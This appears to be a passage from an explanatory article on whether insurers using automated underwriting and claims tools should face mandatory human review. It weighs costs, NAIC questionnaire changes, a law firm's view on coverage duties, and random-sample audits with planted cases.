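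The ten employees would also cost about a million dollars at the earlier hourly rate, and customers would eventually pay for that. A mandate might not produce consistent decisions either, since underwriters at one company priced the same cases so differently. Companies already complain about paperwork. In published comments on an earlier version of the NAIC's questions, one industry letter called the section on data an "overly burdensome manual process". Version 7.0 limits that section to high-risk models, so regulators have accepted part of the complaint.

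McGuireWoods, a law firm that represents policyholders, argues that automated tools cannot replace a thoughtful evaluation of the claim or the insurer's responsibility to look for coverage. That responsibility applies directly to unflagged claims, because software that takes the type of loss from a menu may never discover that the customer is also owed a hire car. McGuireWoods adds that a court may doubt that an insurer investigated properly if its only reason for a decision is an unexplained score. The firm has an interest in the question because it represents policyholders and recommends requesting records of AI use in lawsuits over wrongful denials.

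The case for human review is stronger for life insurance than for small claims. A customer usually has time to dispute a low payment for a dented door, but an applicant who misunderstood a health question may be dead before anyone notices the mistake. A rule requiring insurers to resolve contradictions in their existing records before issuing a policy would address that harm. It would not affect most unflagged applications, because most records contain no contradiction.

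For claims, lawmakers could require a random sample instead of a review of every case. The 3,500 quick reviews in the earlier example cost $175,000, and spending ten minutes on every file costs over five times as much. Reviewing a sample would also measure how many customers the insurer had underpaid, which laws on denials do not do. But an insurer might have little interest in finding mistakes. It could assign its least experienced staff, allow them two minutes per file and report that nearly everything was fine. Regulators would therefore also need to see the reviewers' results on planted cases.
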